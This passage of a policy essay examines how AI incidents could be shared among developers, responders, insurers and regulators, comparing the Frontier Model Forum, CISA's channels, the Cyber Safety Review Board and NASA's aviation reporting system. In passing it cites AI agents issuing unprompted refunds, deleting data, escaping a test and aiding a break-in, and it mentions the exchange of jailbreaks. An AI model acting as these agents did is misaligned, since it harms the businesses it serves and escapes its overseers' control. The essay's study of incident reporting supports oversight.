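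Insurers have better data on how often incidents occur because they know how many policies they have sold and how many claims they have received. In 2021, seven large cyber insurers, including AIG, Chubb and Travelers, founded CyberAcuView to pool data. Claims data can show how much incidents cost, but it contains little about causes, since insurers seldom receive a forensic report. It also omits losses that a policy excludes or that fall below the deductible, so the shop's refunds would probably never appear.

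Six AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) exchange information under a voluntary agreement from March 2025. They are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and other weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. FMF lets recipients use the information only for listed purposes, including safety research, monitoring and planning for incidents.

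According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The update gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how much members share. The small membership probably helps, because five competitors can easily notice a company that takes information and gives none. But deployers, responders, insurers and affected parties are not members. The members' agreement covers model autonomy, so it might apply to an escaped agent, but it probably would not apply to the shop's refunds.

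FMF plays no part in mandatory incident reporting, as it stated at the NIST workshop in May. It wants to keep information sharing separate from mandatory reporting because a company will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. The separation suits FMF's members, but the concern is realistic.

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a channel open to many more companies. Its checklist includes the model's name and version, the systems it could access, the attacker's prompt and the model's response. CISA checks the information, removes names and passes useful parts to companies, other agencies and foreign partners. Colour-coded labels show how widely each recipient may share them.

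A company that uses this channel gets substantial legal protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It does not waive privilege by sharing, regulators may not use the information in enforcement, and the public cannot obtain it through a freedom of information request. However, the law protects only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", roughly signs of an attack and ways to stop one. The playbook also excludes fairness and AI safety, including risks to life, health and property. A company could therefore report a prompt injection with some confidence that it would be protected, but the unprompted refunds, the PocketOS deletion and the biased hiring model would fit the channel poorly or not at all.

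Even this protection is temporary, because a stopgap measure keeps it in force only until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Three dozen business groups have asked Congress to renew the law for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). A lawyer asked to approve a disclosure in early December could not promise that one in January would have the same protection.

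The US government has also planned a dedicated AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security and two other bodies, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. In February 2026 a senior CISA official called it an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Many industries already have such centres, and the information technology industry's, IT-ISAC, argues for using them in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. IT-ISAC has an interest in that outcome, but existing centres do have members who already trust them.

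Anyone can read public databases such as the AI Incident Database, and contributors assemble most entries from press reports, so companies don't have to volunteer information. They omit incidents the press doesn't cover, and journalists rarely know the technical cause of those it does. One classification scheme used with the AI Incident Database therefore records known causes separately from possible ones. The number of entries is a poor measure of how often AI fails, because it also rises when journalists become more interested in AI.

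Public disclosure can work faster than any of these channels. Anthropic began searching its own transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, before OpenAI had published a technical report. The timing suggests that a short public statement was enough to prompt a competitor to investigate.

### When a few responders see most cases

Specialist responders can notice a common fault that no single client would recognise, and this is more likely when there are few responders. Suppose a faulty model update causes 12 incidents in a month, each victim picks a responder at random, and a responder recognises the pattern on its third case. With four responders, at least one is certain to see three cases. The chance falls to about 69% with 12 responders and about 11% with 40. Forty responders could do as well as four by pooling brief descriptions of their cases, but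 competition and their clients' expectation of confidentiality discourage this.

A responder that spots the fault can use the knowledge to win clients, or sell it through the kind of threat intelligence subscription that firms such as CrowdStrike and Mandiant offer. The prospect of a sale gives responders a reason to study their cases carefully, so forbidding sales might leave everyone knowing less. But a small business that cannot afford a subscription may learn of the fault only when its own agent fails. A sensible compromise would be for responders to publish urgent warnings for free and sell the detailed analysis.

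A lesson is easier to spread when the victims all use one hosted model. It only has to reach the developer, which can correct the model for all 10,000 shops, including those that would have ignored the lesson. The developer may also be the first to see the pattern. A shop with three odd refunds would probably blame chance, but the developer could find thousands if it keeps the records and looks.

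The developer and the deployer often each hold part of the necessary information. According to The Future Society's summary, confidentiality clauses typically stop each from examining the other's data. A developer could solve part of this problem by accepting fault reports from any customer's responder and promising not to treat them as a breach of contract.

The developer may also prefer to fix the fault silently, since an announcement could invite claims. A silent fix stops further harm, but the shops won't know to check last month's refunds. A useful notice would give the affected versions, the dates, and a way to search old records for the fault. Such notices are even more important for open-weight models, because the developer cannot update copies that users have already downloaded.

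### A review board and a confidential reporting system

The United States has tried to spread lessons from failures in two very different ways. The Cyber Safety Review Board studied a few major security incidents in depth. The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects short accounts of near misses and other problems from people who work in aviation.

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, after Russian hackers had broken into US agencies through software made by SolarWinds. The board completed three reviews. The last, published in 2024, examined how Chinese hackers had read senior officials' emails through Microsoft's Exchange Online. It concluded that the intrusion "should never have happened" and criticised Microsoft's security culture. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) reports that Microsoft promised to carry out all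 of the board's recommendations and that its chief executive told staff to put security before other priorities. Greene may not be impartial, having helped to design the board and later sat on it, but the review clearly drew a response from one of the world's largest companies.

An accurate finding does not always change much. The Cyber Safety Review Board's first report, on a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, predicted that the problem would persist for years. Log4j was still among attackers' main targets in December 2023, which CISA's *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024) cites as proof that the board was right.

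The board's weaknesses were largely legal and financial. ProPublica reported in 2024 that it consisted of 15 unpaid volunteers, eight from government and seven from companies, and had no full-time staff, dedicated budget or power to demand evidence. The president had told the board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, but it never reviewed it. DHS, which housed the board, said that others had already studied the attack closely. Senator Ron Wyden suspected that a review would have embarrassed the government. It would also have covered a Microsoft flaw that the hackers used. Wyden thought real oversight might have prevented the later email intrusion, but DHS replied that the two incidents were quite different. Although nobody can settle that question now, the episode shows the danger of letting a government department decide whether to examine failures that may include the government's own.

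Some experts on the US Cyber Safety Review Board had conflicts of interest because of their employers. Three members from private companies, including a Google executive, stepped aside from its review of Microsoft, but Microsoft's president still objected to having competitors on the board. An AI review board would find such conflicts harder to avoid, because so few qualified people have no ties to a developer.

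The board also interfered with incident response. In late 2024 it was reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US telephone companies, while responders were still dealing with the intrusion. Greene recalls that victims feared CISA would pass what they said to the board, which made its recommendations through CISA's director. Some were more comfortable talking to the FBI. He now recommends that a board wait until an incident is over before reviewing it, and keep its staff outside CISA. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members before they could finish the review. It kept the order that created the board, but by September 2025 it had appointed no new members.

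The aviation system for sharing lessons began after a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, then started a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 they have sent their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

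| | Cyber Safety Review Board | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies information? | Companies and agencies that agree to cooperate | Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew |
| What protects them? | General laws on sharing information, which some victims doubted would be enough | NASA removes names; the FAA does not use the reports for enforcement, except over accidents and crimes |
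| What do they gain? | A chance to influence the account | Usually no penalty for an unintentional violation, if they report within ten days |
| How much does it produce? | Three reports in three years | About 100,000 reports a year |
| What does it teach best? | The detailed causes of one large failure | Warnings and recurring causes |

Neither design measures frequency well. The board studied too few cases, and nobody knows what share of near misses pilots choose to report.

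Forcing an unwilling company to give evidence requires a law, and so does protection from lawsuits. Voluntary reports depend more on trust, which NASA gained by having no enforcement role and by keeping reporters' names secret for decades. Anonymity also depends on incidents being frequent, because one pilot's mistake is hard to pick out among 100,000. Editing could not have hidden Microsoft's identity in a report.

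Aviation's model of anonymous reporting suits deployers better than frontier developers. Thousands of companies run customer service agents, so a report about mistaken refunds could remain anonymous. If a report says that a frontier developer's agent escaped from a test, most readers could guess the company within three or four tries. Removing the developer's name will not hide its identity, so it needs limits on how others may use the information.

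AI also lacks the incentive that makes pilots report, which is that the FAA can offer to let them keep their licences. AI engineers have no licence and may fear their employer more than the government. The Future Society's summary recommends voiding non-disclosure agreements when they stop staff from reporting hazards to the authorities, which would address that fear more directly than immunity from fines.

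### Proposals for AI

NIST lists incident information sharing as future work, so there is still room for competing designs. The table shows how well three of them address the objections companies are most likely to raise.

| Proposal | Can it keep secrets? | Could it help attackers? | Could readers identify the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymised reports to a trusted intermediary | Yes, if courts and regulators cannot easily obtain the originals | Little, if the intermediary delays details until a fix exists | Unlikely for common failures; likely for rare ones |
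| A federal repository | Only with protection in law | A single store of unfixed faults would attract thieves | Depends on what the public version contains |
| Contracts that require a shareable summary | Partly; a summary may weaken a claim of privilege | Little, if the developer sees it before others do | Likely unless someone other than the client and responder checks it |

Anonymised reporting is the easiest channel to start. Turri's slides for the May workshop, *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), propose a way for engineers and whistleblowers to describe failures without fear of retaliation. But deleting names is not enough to keep a victim anonymous. Suppose 10,000 companies run agents that can issue refunds. A report that gives the victim's industry (shared by 1 in 20), payment provider (1 in 10) and size (1 in 5) leaves about ten candidates, and the date of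 a well-known outage could reduce those to one.

The intermediary could prepare separate incident reports for engineers and insurers. Engineers need the model version and the triggering conditions but not the victim's industry, while insurers need the industry and a range for the loss but not the prompt. Neither group could then easily identify the victim, provided the intermediary prevents them from matching the two reports.

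Turri, who works at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, also suggests a mandatory federal repository of first-hand reports that officials could investigate. This would give the best information on how often incidents happen, but it conflicts somewhat with the anonymous channel, since investigators need to know whom to question. The two should be separate and have different staff, just as pilots report safety problems to NASA rather than to the FAA, which regulates them.

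The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, would give NIST a year to create a voluntary system for companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers to report confirmed or suspected incidents. NIST would have to protect affected parties' confidentiality, and the bill also provides for a public database. It covers events that materially raise the risk to life, health, property or the environment, the safety matters that CISA's playbook excludes. It would also link all reports of one incident to a single identifier, which would help insurers avoid counting a break-in twice if, for example, OpenAI and Hugging Face both reported it.

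The bill's promise of confidentiality concerns affected parties, but the company whose agent did the damage has more to fear from a lawsuit. It needs to know whether a plaintiff or another agency could obtain its report. DHS recently replaced a council in which companies discussed threats to critical infrastructure, and the new one lacks the liability protections that the old one gave participants, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Legal protections for incident reports should cover the act of sharing but leave the underlying facts available to people who were harmed, so that a company can't hide evidence by reporting it.

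Contracts could spread lessons without new legislation from Congress. A retainer could require the responder to write a two-page summary after each serious incident, giving the model version, the agent's tools, what triggered the failure, how often it recurred in tests and which containment step worked. The client could remove identifying details but not the finding. The summary would go to the developer first, then to other clients or an intermediary once a fix existed or an agreed delay had passed.

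The best time for clients to agree to share incident summaries is before any of them has had an incident. Suppose a responder has 1,000 clients, each with a 5% chance a year of a failure worth describing. Each client would receive about 50 summaries a year and contribute one about every 20 years. If contributing a summary costs a client $25,000, the expected cost is $1,250 a year. If each summary it receives saves it only $100 on average, the client saves about $5,000 a year. After an incident, a client faces the full $25,000 and would prefer to withdraw, so the contract has to bind it in advance.

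Breach attorneys would object that plaintiffs could obtain the summary. Limiting it to technical facts, many of which the logs already contain, would reduce this risk but not remove it. A client could also avoid the clause by having its lawyer hire a different firm for its worst incident. Insurers could prevent this by making the summary a condition of payment, whichever firm does the work, much as Trout and colleagues suggest for forensic reports. They would also gain the data they need to price AI cover. The shop with no insurance and no retainer would still contribute nothing, though it could read what others had learned.
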